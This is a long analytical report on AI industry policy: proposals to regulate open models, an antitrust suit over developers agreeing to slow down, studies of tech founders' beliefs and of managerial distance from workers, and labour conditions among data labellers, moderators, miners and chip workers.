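Besides the cost of paperwork, supporters of open models worry that a rule making developers responsible for stopping misuse after release might effectively forbid open models while allowing closed ones, even if it didn't mention either. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, suspend an account or withdraw the model. Once Moonshot has published Kimi's weights, it can't do any of these things for copies on other people's machines.

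Amodei's plan would also weaken some of the competitors on which the rivalry defence depends. It combines domestic rules with controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, blocks on Chinese access to data centres elsewhere, and action against distillation (training one model on another's answers). The best open-weight model, Kimi, is Chinese. If these measures worked, its successors would probably fall further behind, and Anthropic and OpenAI would face less pressure on their prices.

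But Amodei has a reason for combining them. Kimi was 93 days behind in December, and the proposed wait is 60 to 90 days. If each wait delayed the next American model by its full length while Chinese developers carried on, one or two waits could erase the lead. Developers could do other work during the wait, so the real delay might be shorter. Still, a government that wants the leaders to go slowly has to consider the competitors who could catch up.

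There is also a safety case against leaving open models unregulated. VandeHei and Allen note that people can download and customise smaller models until few guardrails remain. Open models bring both the benefits of competition and the risk of misuse because the developer no longer controls them. Rules could require tests of what models can do before release, and restrict only those that would give substantial help with, say, a biological weapon. That would leave most open models available, but it would give whoever designs the tests a great deal of influence. Scott fears that the few companies that build frontier models will design them, because those companies know most about the dangers.

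### Why rivals may not simply agree to slow down

Having few developers makes a joint slowdown easier to arrange. On 12 September 2026, after Amodei published the first essay, the four biggest American developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Six days later, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX's AI business and Google in a federal court in California, claiming that the companies had made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of paid subscriptions. The four named plaintiffs want to represent subscribers nationwide (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

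American antitrust law lets a company offer a worse product or develop a better one slowly, because customers can switch to a competitor. They lose that option if all the main competitors agree to do the same. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs object to the alleged agreement, but not to any company slowing down by itself or to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

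Good intentions are a weak defence for an agreement not to compete. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that the association could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. AI developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a rather similar argument.

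The subscribers still have a difficult case. They have to show an agreement, and four executives publicly praising the same idea may not amount to one. They also have to show harm, even though Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models in November.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support, and asked for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. Both may be right, but about different activities. Two companies can probably share methods for detecting a disobedient model without restricting competition, but agreeing to postpone their next releases is much closer to what the law forbids.

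A statute would largely remove this antitrust difficulty, because a company that obeys a legal limit on the speed of AI development is not making an agreement with its rivals. It would also bind developers that had refused to join a voluntary agreement, and let elected legislators decide how much progress to give up for safety. In late September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves, but official approval does not by itself exempt an agreement from antitrust law. By the beginning of December, Congress had passed no new law on the subject.

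## What founders believe and whether distance changes decisions

When companies promise to police themselves, as AI developers did at the White House in September, much depends on what their leaders believe. According to the detachment claim, founders' beliefs come from their distance from labour. There are at least two rival explanations. Technology may attract people who already held these beliefs before they employed anyone, or founders may believe what saves them money.

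These explanations predict different things. If running a company whose labour is hidden from them shapes founders' views, students who have never run a company should not share those views, founders with distant workforces should hold them most strongly, and meeting the workers should change some minds. If selection explains these views, students entering the industry should already hold them, and founders should apply them to industries in which they have no stake. If self-interest explains them, founders should oppose taxes on the rich and object more to regulation of technology companies than to regulation of banks.

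All three could be partly true, but it matters which is most important. A visit to a labelling office might change the mind of a founder who had never thought about labellers, but it would do little for one who has thought about them and would rather not pay more.

### Founders who favour taxes and dislike unions

*Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2018) reports what were then the two largest political surveys of American economic elites, one of technology entrepreneurs and one of party donors. In February 2017, the researchers invited 4,245 founders and chief executives, chosen at random from Crunchbase, a database of the technology industry. They received 691 replies and analysed the 603 from American citizens and residents. Most of these respondents were millionaires, and the typical respondent's company had raised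 well over $1 million from investors. For comparison, 1,152 party donors and 1,636 members of the public answered the same questions. About 70 of the members of the public said they were millionaires.

Self-interest does badly as an explanation of what the founders thought about tax. Among them, 83 per cent supported higher taxes on people making more than $1 million a year, and 82 per cent supported universal healthcare even if it meant raising taxes. On redistribution in general they were about as liberal as Democratic donors, and three-quarters had supported Hillary Clinton for president the year before. (A founder whose wealth is in unsold shares can favour a higher income tax at fairly little personal cost, so these answers are less selfless than they look.)

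On regulation, the same founders resembled Republican donors. Eighty-two per cent said the government made it too hard to fire workers, and 70 per cent opposed regulating Uber like a taxi company. Seventy-four per cent said unions should have less influence, compared with 33 per cent of Democrats in the general public and 18 per cent of Democratic donors. Broockman and colleagues also asked everyone to choose between four combinations of policies. Sixty per cent of the founders wanted the government to tax the wealthy for social programmes but not to regulate business tightly. Only 30 per cent of the millionaires in the public sample chose that combination, and it did not win a majority in any other adult group.

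Malhotra summed up this outlook for Gelfand (2020), in *The Rise of the 'Liberaltarian'*, as letting markets operate and redistributing income afterwards. Ferenstein filled it out in Brookings' *A deeper look at Silicon Valley's long-term politics*, where he reported that 80 per cent of the founders would put economic growth ahead of policies that made people more equal but slowed growth. Interviews with dozens of founders had persuaded him that they had a coherent philosophy and were not just opportunists. (Google and Facebook give money to Brookings, which says that this did not influence the article.)

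In this philosophy, a low-paid worker gets help as a citizen, through taxes and public healthcare, but not as an employee, through a union or protection from dismissal. Someone who holds it may care a good deal about poor people and still think the company owes its workers nothing beyond the going wage. Holding this view is different from forgetting that workers exist, and more information about them would not obviously change it.

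One survey question comes close to the fourth step of the detachment claim, that founders attribute success to invention alone. Respondents rated from 1 to 4 how strongly they agreed that entrepreneurs get too much credit and that hard-working ordinary people are the backbone of the country. Founders averaged 2.2, while Democrats and Republicans among the public both averaged about 3. Founders therefore seem to think that entrepreneurs deserve their credit. But Republican donors averaged 2.1, and presumably few of them run software companies, so people can reach this opinion without ever hiring anyone through a website.

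### Flowers, Uber and the test for self-interest

Broockman and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether founders defend free markets only when their own industry benefits. They asked a random half of each group whether it was fair for Uber to raise its fares when demand was high, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise their prices on a holiday. Founders have nothing to gain from higher flower prices, but 96 per cent of those asked called the florists' increase fair, about the same as the 93 per cent who approved of Uber's. Most Democrats and Republicans in the public thought the florists' increase was unfair.

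A second experiment changed a few words in the statement that government regulation does more harm than good. Naming the technology industry raised founders' agreement by 0.28 points on a four-point scale, while naming the financial industry lowered it by 0.5. Naming technology raised Democratic donors' agreement by more, 0.46 points, so the founders' increase is not clear evidence of self-interest. Founders were more hostile to regulation than Democratic donors but no more protective of the technology industry.

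Almost as many of the founders wanted to weaken public-sector unions (72 per cent) as private-sector ones (76 per cent), though few of them would ever have to bargain with teachers' or police unions. Ferenstein links this to many founders' support for charter schools, which are often public but without a teachers' union, and can dismiss bad teachers more easily.

These results show that founders' views go beyond their immediate interests, but they can't rule out self-interest. Broockman told Gelfand he was sure that some of these views had to do with it. A founder loses nothing by approving of a florist's prices, and a general principle against interfering with employers suits founders because they are employers themselves.

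### What the Stanford students already believed

If founders learn their views from running companies, people who have not yet run one should think differently. In March 2018 Broockman and colleagues put the same questions to undergraduates at Stanford, the American university that produces the most technology founders. They compared computer science students with biology students, who also study science but are less likely to enter the technology industry.

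The computer science students already thought much like founders. Fifty-seven per cent of them chose taxing the wealthy without tightly regulating business, close to the founders' 60 per cent, compared with 39 per cent of the biology students. They also judged Uber's and the florists' prices as founders did, while the biology students did not. Students are very unlikely to have formed these opinions through years of directing contractors in the Philippines, so the result favours selection.

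This doesn't rule out experience as a cause. Students talk to each other, take internships and hear from successful graduates, so some of them may have absorbed the industry's outlook before joining it. They may also have been thinking of their future incomes. Nobody followed the same people from university into business, so it remains possible that views students hold loosely become firmer once they have employees to pay.

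There is also an exception, and it concerns the subject most relevant here. On unions, the computer science students answered like other Democrats. Suppose a third of them wanted unions to have less influence, as in the Democratic public. For selection alone to turn that third into 74 per cent of founders, the students who disliked unions would have to be nearly six times as likely as their classmates to start a company:

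0.33 × 5.8 / (0.33 × 5.8 + 0.67) ≈ 0.74

Starting a company may well appeal to people who want to be in charge, but that seems unlikely to explain a sixfold difference between founders and students. Something about running a business probably turns people against unions, although the founders were also older than the students, so the difference may be generational.

This supports experience as an explanation, though perhaps not the experience that the detachment claim describes. An employer who comes to dislike unions has usually faced workers' demands, or worried about facing them. Employers whose workers are out of sight and easy to replace have less reason to think about unions at all. Deciding between these possibilities would require comparing founders whose staff work in the same office with founders who hire through a platform, which Broockman and colleagues did not do. Nor did they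 ask about data labellers, miners or suppliers. Their respondents also answered years before the current AI boom, and the founders' party loyalties in particular may have changed since.

### What billionaires' tweets can show

Surveys rarely reach the very richest founders. For *A class for itself?*, Brockmann, Drews and Torpey (2021) approached everyone on the *Forbes* list of the 100 richest people in technology and obtained one face-to-face interview, so they turned to what these people had published. Thirty of the hundred had a verified Twitter account in English. Brockmann and colleagues collected 49,790 tweets from these thirty and the same number from a random sample of American users, then counted words from prepared lists.

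Words to do with merit appeared in 4,633 of the billionaires' tweets and 2,267 of the ordinary users'. Brockmann and colleagues concluded that the technology elite has a more meritocratic view of the world. They also looked for a sense of mission in the letters in which 17 of the hundred had promised to give away at least half their wealth, and on the websites of 60 charitable foundations. The technology donors often promised to make the world a better place, but other very rich donors did so just as often. "Education" and "research" were among the most frequent words on the foundations' websites, while "government" and "state" were not in the top fifty. Their absence recalls Barbrook and Cameron's complaint that entrepreneurs forget what the public paid for, but it is weak evidence for that complaint because a foundation's website exists to describe the foundation's own work.

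This method ignores context. The merit list included every word beginning with "great", which was one of the two most common words in the billionaires' tweets. The democracy list included "popular" and anything beginning with "conferenc". A tweet such as "Great to see so many customers at our conference" would therefore count towards both merit and democracy. Brockmann and colleagues checked the merit result against a longer, established list of achievement words and again found about twice as many in the billionaires' tweets, but such a list also picks up a lot of ordinary advertising. All their topics together, including emotional tone, explained only about 5 per cent of the difference between the two groups.

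Their finding on democracy is the weakest. In ordinary users' tweets, words about money and words about democracy went together very slightly, with a correlation of 0.05. In the billionaires' tweets the correlation was 0.01. Brockmann and colleagues took this to mean that the billionaires deny a connection between money and democracy. They called it logically inconsistent, because in the same tweets words about power correlated with words about money (0.21) and with words about democracy (0.11). Correlations don't work that way. If *a* and *b* are two of the correlations among three quantities, the third can be anything within

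*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

With 0.21 and 0.11, that is anywhere from about −0.95 to 0.99. A correlation of 0.01 is perfectly consistent with the other two.

The study does show that very rich technology leaders talk in public about achievement and the future far more than most people do. We would expect this under any of the three explanations, and also because many of these leaders were selling something. Brockmann and colleagues acknowledge that public relations staff may have written some of the tweets, and that the leaders' apparent attitude to money and democracy could be strategic.

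### Layoffs near headquarters and far away

The detachment claim is about decisions as well as beliefs, and decisions are easier to observe. The most useful studies compare how one company treats workers at different distances from the person in charge.

Landier, Nair and Wulf (2007), in *Trade-offs in Staying Close*, used records on the divisions of more than 250 large American companies between 1986 and 1999. They could not see layoffs directly, so they counted one whenever a division's staff fell by 50 or more in a year. Divisions in the same state as headquarters had a 3.5 per cent lower probability of layoffs than divisions elsewhere, after accounting for each division's size and sales growth and the company's performance. The gap remained when they also accounted for the education of workers in each industry and whether the division was part of the company's main business.

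Companies that sold divisions both inside and outside their home state also sold the home-state ones later, by 88 days on average. A company's shares beat the market by about 1.7 per cent on the day it announced a sale in its home state, and by about 0.9 per cent when the division was elsewhere. Landier and colleagues suggest that shareholders took a local sale as a sign that the chief executive was willing to put their interests first.

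Bosses might spare nearby workers because they know the division well and may see a way to rescue it, or because they would be embarrassed to lay off people they will meet at the supermarket. Landier and colleagues found some support for the first explanation, because the gap between nearby and distant workers was wider in industries where important facts are hard to put into numbers. But the gap appeared only at companies with headquarters in counties of fewer than about 800,000 people. Knowing a division well should be just as useful in a big city, so this suggests that embarrassment matters too.

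Bassanini, Caroli and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy Is the Crown*, looked for this social cost in France. They studied layoffs at 18,909 workplaces from 2003 to 2009, comparing each branch only with others of the same company. For every additional 100 kilometres from headquarters, a branch's layoff rate was 4.7 per cent higher. But companies choose where to put their branches, and may already have closed the worst of the distant ones. To correct for this, they calculated how far away each branch would have been if the company had placed it purely to reach customers. They used this hypothetical distance to predict the real one, which raised the estimate to 6.7 per cent.

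The effect is modest. A branch with 1,000 workers and an average layoff rate would lay off about 13 people a quarter. Moving it 100 kilometres further away would add slightly less than one layoff a quarter.

As in America, the effect appeared only where headquarters were in sparsely populated areas. It also appeared only where the chief executive lived within 50 kilometres of headquarters. Bassanini and colleagues argue that poor information about distant branches could not produce this pattern, because it would affect a chief executive who lived far from headquarters just as much. The evidence on where chief executives lived is weaker than the rest because it comes from fewer companies and, in the simpler version of the analysis, the difference between those who lived near headquarters and those who lived farther away is small enough to be chance.

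The nine interviews with chief executives are at least as revealing as the statistics. The executives knew what a layoff does to people. One thought about the loss of pay, the search for another job and the effect on the children. Another had grown up around the family company and as a child had known every employee's name and clothing size. As an adult he hired a personnel manager, whom he called "a kind of shield", to spare him direct contact. After he dismissed a man whose children went to school with his own, the man refused to drive the executive's son to a football match. A third lived on the edge of Paris, about 130 kilometres from his headquarters, and said this helped him keep his distance.

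These managers were well informed and chose distance because of what they knew, much as Jefferson did with his dumb waiter, whereas the detachment claim is that distance causes ignorance. The results therefore support the claim about decisions, since workers far from the boss fared somewhat worse, but give little support to the claim about beliefs.

They also make it doubtful that simply moving the work closer would help. Landier and colleagues found that closeness gave workers no protection in places as populous as Santa Clara County, which has nearly two million people and is home to NVIDIA's headquarters. A data labeller could work in the same city as a chief executive and still be a stranger to them.

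### What bosses do with better information

Distance does keep some facts from headquarters, and *Proximity and Investment* (Giroud, 2011) uses new airline routes to measure the consequences. In 1985 an executive in Boston visiting a factory in Memphis had to change planes in Atlanta. The next year Northwest Airlines opened a hub in Memphis and began direct flights, which made the factory much easier to visit even though it was no closer to Boston.

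Giroud found 10,533 American factories that gained a quicker route to their headquarters in this way between 1977 and 2005. He compared the change in investment at these factories with the change over the same years at factories that had not gained one. To take invented figures, if investment rose from $2.5 million to $2.9 million at the first kind of factory and from $2.5 million to $2.7 million at the second, the new route would account for $200,000 of the increase. He also allowed for local booms and company-wide changes, either of which might have led to both new flights and new investment.

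After a new route opened, investment at the factory rose by 8 to 9 per cent and productivity by 1.3 to 1.4 per cent. The effect was significant only when the route cut the round trip by at least two hours. It was stronger in the earlier years, before executives could use email and video calls to find out what was happening at the factory. The routes were not opened to change executives' attitudes to labour, so this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than a survey could give.

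The finding supports one premise of the detachment claim, that people in charge know less about distant workplaces and act differently when they can visit. But Giroud studied investment and productivity, and he attributes the finding to executives being able to monitor the factory more closely. New machinery can make work safer, but it can also replace workers. Giroud gives the example of Ray Kroc, who built up the McDonald's chain and could watch one of its restaurants through binoculars from his living room. Kroc wrote that this drove the manager crazy and that the crew worked extremely hard. He was not detached from the crew's labour, but his attention may have made them less happy.

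### What managers learn at business school

A manager's ideas can change workers' pay even if the manager's distance from them stays the same. Acemoglu, He and le Maire (2025), in *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing*, studied what happened when a chief executive with a business degree replaced one without. Within five years, workers' earnings were 6 per cent lower in American companies, and wages were 3 per cent lower in Danish ones, than at companies that had not made such a change. Output, investment and employment grew no faster, but profits rose, apparently because the companies were paying their workers less.

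A struggling company might hire a business graduate to cut costs, and the graduate would then look responsible for cuts that were coming anyway. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases where the previous chief executive had retired or, in Denmark, died. The results were similar. Pay at the companies had also not been falling behind before the new manager arrived.

In the Danish data, the difference appeared when foreign demand for a company's products rose for reasons outside its control. Managers without business degrees shared some of the gain with workers. If value added per worker rose by 10 per cent, wages rose by 1.7 per cent, or $850 for someone earning $50,000. Wages did not rise at all under managers with business degrees. When foreign demand fell, both kinds of manager behaved much the same, probably because cutting wages is hard for anyone.

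Selection could contribute here too, since people who dislike sharing profits may be drawn to business school. An earlier version of the study, *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing* (2022), addressed this by studying Danish students whose role models had influenced their choice of degree. It attributed the effect to what people learn in business education rather than to the kind of person who enrols. The 2025 version leaves the matter to a companion paper. Acemoglu and colleagues think the important lessons were that a company exists to serve its shareholders and that a well-run company is lean.

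This qualifies Shestakofsky's emphasis on investors in his study of AllDone. The American companies that Acemoglu and colleagues studied all had shareholders to satisfy, yet who ran them changed workers' pay by several per cent. So founders' beliefs can affect workers even under pressure from investors. But the beliefs in this case seem to have been learned in a classroom. The results would fit a chief executive who works beside the production line and has learned to see wages as a cost to minimise just as well as one who has never seen the line.

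Only 14 of the 100 technology billionaires in Brockmann and colleagues' study had an MBA, so few of them learned such ideas while studying for one. They could have picked up similar ideas from investors and advisers, but Acemoglu and colleagues did not test that.

### How far this applies to AI founders

The studies of distance and management cover ordinary firms rather than AI developers. These include large American companies in the 1980s and 1990s, French firms with several branches, factories, and Danish businesses with as few as six employees. Nearly all the workers in the studies were on the company's own payroll, but data labellers usually are not. An AI developer that ends a labelling contract may put hundreds of people out of work without laying off any of its own employees.

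None of these studies measured how far AI founders are from the labour they depend on, or compared the decisions of founders nearer to it with those of founders further away. The French results can't safely be extended to them either. Manila is about 11,000 kilometres from San Francisco, and at the French rate a branch that far away would have a layoff rate six to eight times the average. The effect probably fades long before that, because once a boss has no chance of running into the workers, another thousand kilometres can hardly make it easier to dismiss them.

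The number of contracts between a founder and the workers who label data might predict the founder's decisions better than the number of kilometres between them. So might the number of hours the founder has spent with such workers in the past year. Scale AI has its headquarters in the same city as Anthropic and OpenAI, but several contracts can separate any of these companies from the people who label the data.

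A company could test this fairly cheaply on its own purchasing managers. It could send a randomly chosen half of them to spend a week in a labelling office, then compare the contracts each group signed during the following year, looking at minimum pay, limits on disturbing material and what happens when a worker complains. The experiment would not work on founders, because there are too few of them. If only ten people ran frontier developers, each group would have five, and one unusually generous or stingy founder could decide the result.

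## Working conditions along the supply chain and who answers for them

Pay and hazards differ a great deal among data workers, miners, factory workers and builders, and so does the share of their work that is for AI. A purchasing manager who spent a week in a labelling office in Nairobi would probably meet university graduates on short contracts, some of them afraid to complain, but would learn little about life at a lithium mine in Argentina or a memory-chip plant in South Korea.

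### What data workers earn

Nobody has a reliable count of the people who do data work. Dragstra (2026), in *A Historic Milestone for Platform Workers Worldwide*, cites a World Bank estimate that between 154 and 435 million people found work through online platforms in 2023. That wide range includes all kinds of online freelancers, such as designers and programmers, as well as data labellers. Spending is a little easier to estimate. According to Tubaro (2025), in *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence*, business analysts valued the market for human data services at $3.77 billion in 2024 and forecast that it would reach $17.1 billion in 2030. Their forecast implies growth of about 29 per cent a year, so they expect AI to keep needing human work in the near future.

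*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent study of African data workers. Three researchers and five members of the African Content Moderators Union searched the websites of companies that the union members knew from experience. The researchers needed the members' help because outsourcing firms change their names and sometimes describe labelling as call-centre work. The study identified 17 firms, ten of which now operate in 43 of Africa's 55 countries. Most of the firms' clients are North American or European.

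The map is more reliable on where these firms operate than on how many people they employ. It lists 3,047,956 employees for Africashore, which would make that company a bigger employer than Walmart, and 410,000 for Teleperformance Nigeria, which is close to the worldwide staff of its French parent company.

Pidoux and colleagues also received 81 replies to an online questionnaire, which the union sent through its own network. Of the 58 people who answered the question on pay, 47 had earned $500 a month or less. (The paper counts 42, apparently leaving out the five who had earned under $100.) Thirty-eight of 62 had worked more than eight hours a day. Fifteen of 63 had contracts shorter than three months, and another seven had no contract.

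The most common complaints were low pay, which 56 of 63 people reported, and high emotional stress, which 54 reported. Fifty-two feared reprisals for speaking up, and 42 mentioned strict confidentiality agreements. Both the fear and the agreements would help keep bad news from reaching a developer, even if its founder wanted to hear it.

The sample is far from typical of African data workers. Sixty-seven of the 81 respondents were unemployed, and former staff may be angrier than current staff, or freer to talk. Of the 68 who named an employer, 48 had worked for Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company with a large office in Nairobi. Only three respondents had done labelling but no moderation. Pidoux and colleagues call the survey exploratory, but they also describe poor conditions as consistent across countries. The survey can't establish this, because only four of the 66 people who gave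 a location were outside Kenya. It is good evidence that many former moderators at one large contractor had similar complaints.

### When the pay beats local alternatives

The survey compares respondents' pay with average Kenyan earnings of $590 a month. That average covers formal jobs, but most Kenyans work informally, often for much less. In late 2024 the minimum wage for a general labourer in Nairobi was roughly $125 a month. A moderator on $400 a month was badly paid for a graduate but earned about three times that minimum.

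A randomised trial published in 2021 by economists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that young people in Nairobi who received training and a referral for a job at Sama later earned more, on average, than those who received neither. This supports the claim by Sama's defenders that the company creates opportunities, although higher earnings are poor compensation for a psychological illness.

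Tubaro describes data workers in Argentina who keep an ordinary job, with its legal protections, and take on tasks for American platforms to earn dollars during an economic crisis. Many are university-educated men in their twenties and thirties who know how to use digital wallets and informal markets to get a better exchange rate. Fewer of them give up data work than in neighbouring countries.

Data workers in Madagascar usually have salaried jobs in small local firms that serve French start-ups. Nine in ten are under 35, and three-quarters have degrees. Their employers provide desks and computers, but the jobs are often temporary and the pay is low for the capital, Antananarivo, so many workers live with their parents. Promotion is difficult because French clients keep control of the work or give middle-management jobs to more experienced contractors in North Africa.

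Tubaro argues that AI companies are free riders in both Argentina and Madagascar, because Argentine employers provide the security that platforms don't, and Madagascan parents house workers whose wages don't cover the rent. The argument is stronger for Madagascar, because a full-time worker who can't afford to leave home is in a much worse position than a teacher in Buenos Aires who labels images in the evening. The teacher has a second job, as people do everywhere, and few would say that a private tutoring client exploits the teacher's school.

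### Expert data work

As models improved, developers began to need corrections from people who knew more than the models did. In September 2025 xAI dismissed about 500 generalist annotators and said it would increase its number of specialists tenfold. The next month the recruiting company Mercor said it was paying more than 30,000 contractors a total of over $1.5 million a day, at an average of more than $85 an hour.

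An hour's pay at that rate is about a week's pay for many of the Kenyan respondents, but Mercor's figures imply only about 17,600 hours of work a day, an average of 35 minutes per contractor. Some contractors presumably worked full days while others had no work. This is manageable for a lawyer who does the tasks on top of a salary, as in Argentina, but precarious for one who needs them to replace a salary.

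Expert work has replaced some generalist jobs, as it did at xAI, but there is little sign that it has replaced low-paid work overall. Tubaro cites evidence that the share of data work done in poorer countries was rising. In April 2026 Sama still had more than a thousand people in Nairobi working on a Meta contract. Some low-paid workers are also well educated. The union members who helped write the African study all have degrees, in subjects such as psychology and international relations. Where a person lives and what the client is buying seem to affect pay at least as much as education does.

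### Miners

The connection with AI is weakest for miners. Most lithium and cobalt goes into batteries for cars and consumer goods, and manufacturers would still need these metals if nobody trained another model.

Tubaro discusses an attempt by Berthelot and colleagues to estimate AI's share of mining. They found that running a generative AI service for a year used up minerals and metals equivalent to making 5,659 smartphones, almost entirely because of web servers and users' own devices. A thousand such services would be equivalent to about 5.7 million phones, while people buy more than a billion phones a year. The biggest AI services are presumably much larger than the one studied, but the calculation suggests that phone owners are responsible for more mining than AI developers.

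Tubaro uses the term "dual footprint" for AI's effects on both the environments and the people that supply its resources. The study draws on existing publications and official data to trace how both minerals and data work flow out of Argentina and Madagascar. Argentina has about a fifth of the world's known lithium and is the second-largest exporter of it to the United States. It had 28 social conflicts over mining in 2022, fewer than Chile or Mexico but more than Brazil. Madagascar exports nickel and cobalt to Japan and South Korea, mostly from the vast Ambatovy mine. In 2021 mining accounted for 32 per cent of the country's exports but only about 1 per cent of government revenue, so little of the money was available for schools or clinics.

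The two cases show that one poor country can supply both minerals and data work without gaining much from either. They do not measure how much of the harm is due to AI, and Madagascar's minerals and data work go to different countries. Tubaro also does not report what individual miners earn or how often they are injured.

The best-known evidence on mining conditions comes from the Democratic Republic of Congo, which mines about three-quarters of the world's cobalt. For a 2016 report, Amnesty International and a Congolese partner interviewed 87 current and former miners. The miners described people digging by hand in tunnels liable to collapse, usually without masks or gloves. Children said they worked up to 12 hours a day for one or two dollars. The report put the number of people mining by hand in southern Congo at 110,000 to 150,000. These figures are ten years old and leave out the large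 mechanised mines, which now produce most Congolese cobalt.

### Factory workers and builders

Most published evidence on working conditions in electronics assembly, including the long shifts and suicides at Foxconn's Chinese plants, comes from factories that make phones and laptops. AI servers are bulky, and companies make them in much smaller numbers and partly in other countries, so this evidence is only a rough guide to conditions in server assembly.

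Workers in chip plants face a different hazard because they handle toxic chemicals. In 2007 Hwang Yu-mi, who had worked on a Samsung chip line in South Korea, died of leukaemia at 22. Her father and other families campaigned for more than a decade, while Samsung denied that the work had caused the illnesses. In 2018 it apologised for failing to manage the risks properly and agreed to pay up to 150 million won (then about $133,000) per case. A South Korean government study of about 200,000 chip workers the following year found that the women were roughly one and a half times as likely to develop leukaemia as women workers in general. A comparison with the whole population would make factories look safer than they are, because people who are already ill are less likely to have jobs.

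These illnesses date from the production of ordinary memory chips, long before the AI boom. Samsung now also makes the fast memory that sits next to AI processors, so the connection to AI is closer. However, newer plants are more automated and expose fewer people to chemicals.

Of the four groups, data-centre builders are the most directly tied to AI and the best paid in the United States, where Jensen Huang described six-figure salaries. Their main risk is a fatal accident. Official American figures for 2023 show 9.6 deaths per 100,000 full-time construction workers, compared with 3.5 for all workers. At that rate, a site with 2,500 people would average one death about every four years. The figure covers all construction, from house roofs to bridges, so a well-run data-centre site may be considerably safer.

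### From a moderator in Nairobi to Meta

In Kenya, complaints from workers who moderated Facebook posts have reached both the contractor, Sama, and Facebook's owner, Meta. Although the complaints began with moderation rather than AI training, moderators' decisions also train the software that detects banned posts. Sama's Kenyan staff did similar work for ChatGPT, classifying disturbing text for less than two dollars an hour.

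*In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes a Facebook moderator at Sama, called Wabe in the article, who had previously taught university science courses. Within a few weeks of starting, he recognised friends in the material he was reviewing. A moderator could complain to a supervisor at Sama, but Sama did not write Facebook's rules and couldn't easily slow the work without failing its client. Meta could set the rules and slow the work, but it had no employment contract with the moderators.

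Daniel Motaung, who had tried to organise a union at Sama and lost his job, sued Sama and Meta in 2022. The following year Sama stopped doing content moderation, Meta moved the work to another contractor, Majorel, and about 185 moderators sued all three companies. Two of the union members who worked on the African study lost their jobs in that transfer, shortly before their contracts were due to end.

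Meta argued that it did not employ the moderators and that Kenyan courts had no authority over it. In June 2023 a judge disagreed in an interim ruling, finding that the moderators did Meta's work, on Meta's systems and to Meta's standards, which made Meta their employer and Sama its agent. Meta appealed, and in September 2024 the Court of Appeal allowed the cases to go ahead, but neither decision established that Meta had harmed anyone.

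Medical evidence came later that year from a Nairobi psychiatrist, who had examined 144 of the moderators and diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in all of them, usually severe. They had joined a lawsuit over their health, so their rate of illness can't be applied to moderators in general, but if the work were harmless, selection alone would be unlikely to explain 144 diagnoses. Meta has said that its contracts require counselling and pay above the local industry standard. If so, either the contractors did not provide what the contracts required, or those requirements were not enough to protect the moderators.

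Another 30 former moderators are suing for a total of 3.6 billion shillings, or about $930,000 each. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni) reports that one of them accuses Meta and Sama's Kenyan company of intimidation and of dismissing people who did not conform. In November 2026, more than four years after Motaung sued, Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, was still asking who is accountable.

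The moderators have nevertheless got further in court than Congolese miners. Children injured in cobalt mines, and the families of some who died, sued Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft, Dell and Tesla in the United States. An appeals court rejected the case in March 2024, holding that buying cobalt through a global supply chain did not make the companies participants in a venture with the mines. The Kenyan judge could cite Meta's daily control over each moderator's work, whereas Apple did not direct the miners.

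A government may also hesitate to take the workers' side. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, argues that Kenya's government has in effect sided with Meta because it wants outsourcing jobs. That essay concerns a separate case, over posts that preceded the murder of an Ethiopian professor, but Pidoux and colleagues report that moderators have also had problems with the authorities. These problems have kept their union from registering, which cuts it off from independent funding.

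The government's worry about jobs has a basis. In April 2026 Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi after losing a Meta contract it had tried to keep, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Meta may have left for reasons unrelated to the lawsuits. Either way, Sama rather than Meta had to issue the redundancy notices under Kenyan employment law.

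### What developers disclose

Outsiders could more easily assign responsibility if developers published who does their data work and on what terms. The first Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard published in October 2023 by researchers at Stanford and other universities, included seven questions on whether developers disclose details of data labour, such as where the workers live, what they earn and which protections they have. Ten developers together obtained 17 per cent of the available points on those questions.

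The average score for openness fell from 58 out of 100 the year before to 40 in the December 2025 edition. The questions and the companies had changed, so part of the fall may reflect a harder test. IBM scored 95, which suggests that a large company can answer most such questions without serious harm to its business. The score measures disclosure, not working conditions, so a developer that published a wage of one dollar an hour would do better on the question about wages than one that paid twenty dollars and kept it private.

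### Supply-chain due diligence in the European Union

In their study of AI supply chains, Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four responses to harm: recourse stops it, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it, and prevention keeps it from happening. They meant harm from AI systems, such as a biased decision, but the distinction also applies to labour. The Kenyan moderators, for example, are seeking reparation years after leaving the job.

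Supply-chain due diligence is meant to prevent harm by requiring a company to find and address labour or environmental problems among its suppliers. The European Union adopted a due diligence directive in 2024 and cut it back sharply in early 2026. According to *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive* (Exten-Wright, 2026), the directive now generally applies to European companies with 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and to foreign companies with €1.5 billion in turnover inside the EU. Companies must comply from 26 July 2029.

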